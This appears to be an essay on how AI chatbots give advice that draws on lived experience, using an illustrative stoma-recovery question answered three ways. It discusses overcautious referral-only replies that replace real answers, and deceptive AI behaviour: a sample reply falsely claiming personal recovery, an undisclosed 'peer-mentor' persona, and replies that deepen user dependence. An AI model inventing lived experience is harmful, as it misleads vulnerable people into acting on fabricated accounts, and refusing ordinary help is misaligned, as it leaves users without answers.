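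A more serious worry is that some people ask a model because they have no one else, and being referred to a support group may feel like being sent away. A person who has a rare condition or lives hours from the nearest group may have heard that advice many times. The peer specialists in New Jersey could have told developers that a referral to a disconnected phone number, or to a service people can't reach by bus, is worse than no referral.

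OpenAI's own examples support the complaint, and suggest that a referral is at its worst when it replaces an answer. In the October 2025 edition, a user says they might kill themselves, and one of the replies that OpenAI marks as a violation begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" before giving a crisis line. The approved reply also gives crisis lines, but only after responding to what the person has said. In another example, a user asks about shares. OpenAI marks a reply as a violation because it only explains why the model can't advise, and approves one that says much the same but then offers to help.

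So the model should answer first, then also suggest talking to a person and ask whom the user already has in their life. Chen's other experiments suggest why a reply's effect is hard to judge from its words alone. Chen scored replies from 0, for those that encourage users to turn to people in their lives, to 6, for those that present the model as the user's only support. Human raters agreed well about the extremes, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but hardly at all about the middle. Showing an automated judge the whole conversation did not make its scores more consistent. Chen suggests that a reply's meaning depends on the user's circumstances. For example, "I'm here with you" is harmless to someone with plenty of friends but may make an isolated person more dependent on the model.

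Some people have nobody to ask who shares their situation. If a blind person with a stoma asks how to check the plate by touch, the model can say that it found no account by anyone like them, explain what it has worked out from other people's advice, and suggest trying the method once with a nurse watching. If the method works, the model could suggest that the person write it up for others in the same position.

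The remaining objection is that a story isn't a lie if the user asked for it. A woman who wants to rehearse telling her brother that she has relapsed may ask a model to play him. She knows he isn't there, so she isn't deceived. OpenAI makes the same point about invented statistics for a satirical article, where the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". Reminding her every few lines that the model isn't her brother would ruin the rehearsal.

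The objection is right, but only for fiction that the user requested. The woman's request for a brother doesn't justify a company choosing a persona without telling her. The parents in Hong Kong were given a "peer-mentor" called Allie that had never brought up a child, and none of them had asked for that persona. Requested fiction can also turn into real advice. If the woman stops and asks "Did it get easier for you, after you told people?", she may be talking to the brother, or she may have started to hope that a real person is answering. A model that can't tell should break character for one sentence to say that it has no experience of relapse, then offer to continue.

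Stepping out of character may be harder after a long conversation. Chen set up two kinds of relationship between a user and a model, one with heavy dependence and one with clear boundaries. Chen then replaced the instructions that had created them and continued both with identical neutral messages. The two stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. The study used small open models and measured dependence rather than belief in a character. Still, a notice on the first screen is unlikely to undo the effect of fifty friendly replies, so the model should repeat it when someone is about to rely on the story.

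### The stoma question answered three ways

The person just home from hospital wanted to know how to return to work and swimming. The three answers below are illustrations written for comparison, not model output. All three include the correct tip about the filter sticker, so they differ mainly in what the reader learns about where the advice comes from.

The first makes a false experience claim:

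> I remember being so nervous about this! I was back at my desk six weeks after my operation and in the pool by week ten. I put the little sticker over the filter and nobody noticed. I was fine, and you will be too.

The second has a bare disclaimer:

> As an AI, I don't have personal experience and can't give medical advice. Most people recover within about eight weeks and can then return to work and swimming. Covering the bag's filter with a sticker may help. Everyone is different, so I'd suggest consulting your healthcare team and considering a support group.

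The third gives specific signals with sources and a route to people who have a stoma:

> I've never had a stoma, so this comes from the NHS, patient charities and people who have described their own. The NHS says recovery from a colostomy usually takes around eight weeks, with no heavy lifting, and that you can go back to work once you feel well enough and are comfortable looking after the bag. If your surgery was an emergency, I wouldn't promise your employer a date yet, because in one survey of emergency patients who had jobs, about four in ten couldn't return to the same one. The bags are waterproof, but a new plate needs 12 hours to stick, and you could try a long bath before the pool. Tasha, who wrote about swimming with a stoma in 2020, covers the filter with the sticker from the box and dries the bag with a hairdryer afterwards, though your skin may not suit her routine. People feel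 very differently about being seen. One patient goes to the beach in a swimsuit and tells curious children the bag is a dressing, while another won't go until they find the right swimsuit. People who gave up swimming probably write about it less, so what I found may be too positive. I don't know your pool, but you could ring and ask whether the disabled changing room has a dryer. Everyone who answers Colostomy UK's helpline has a stoma, so you could ask one of them what the first swim was like. Is there a part of it you're dreading?

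The table compares them on the five parts of advice from experience.

| Part of the advice | False experience claim | Bare disclaimer | Specific signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | One invented recovery that reads like a forecast | The usual recovery time, with no hint of who does worse | The usual time, and a group of patients for whom it may not hold |
| Technique | A correct tip supported by a swim that never happened | The same tip from nowhere in particular | The same tip from a named person, with a date and a caution |
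| What it is like | Made up | Missing | Two patients who feel differently |
| Local knowledge | Missing, and the reader isn't told | Missing, and the reader isn't told | Missing, but the reader learns what to ask and whom |
| Standing | Faked | None | None of its own, but a way to reach people who have it |

A false claim of lived experience would probably comfort many readers most, since people tend to find the same words more supportive when they think a person wrote them. The comfort lasts only until they learn that a model did. Before then, someone recovering from emergency surgery might tell their employer to expect them back in six weeks because they believed an invented account of someone who managed it.

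The bare disclaimer describes the speaker accurately but gives almost no information about the advice. A reader can't tell that the eight-week figure comes from the NHS and the sticker tip from a patient, or that either might not apply to them. "Everyone is different" is true but leaves out how people differ. The disclaimer also doesn't prevent a small mistake. Eight weeks is the usual recovery time after a colostomy, but the answer applies it to any stoma.

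The specific answer has the drawback of being much longer than the others. Going by Steyvers and colleagues' results, some readers will trust it more just because of its length. In a live conversation, the model could deal with work first and leave swimming for the next reply, or ask which is more urgent. It could also have asked at the start what kind of stoma the person has and whether the operation was planned, then left out whatever didn't apply.

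The answer still can't give the swimmer what a volunteer can, and the usefulness of its last paragraph depends on the helpline it names. Whoever offers the model to the public should ring the number occasionally to check that someone with a stoma still answers.
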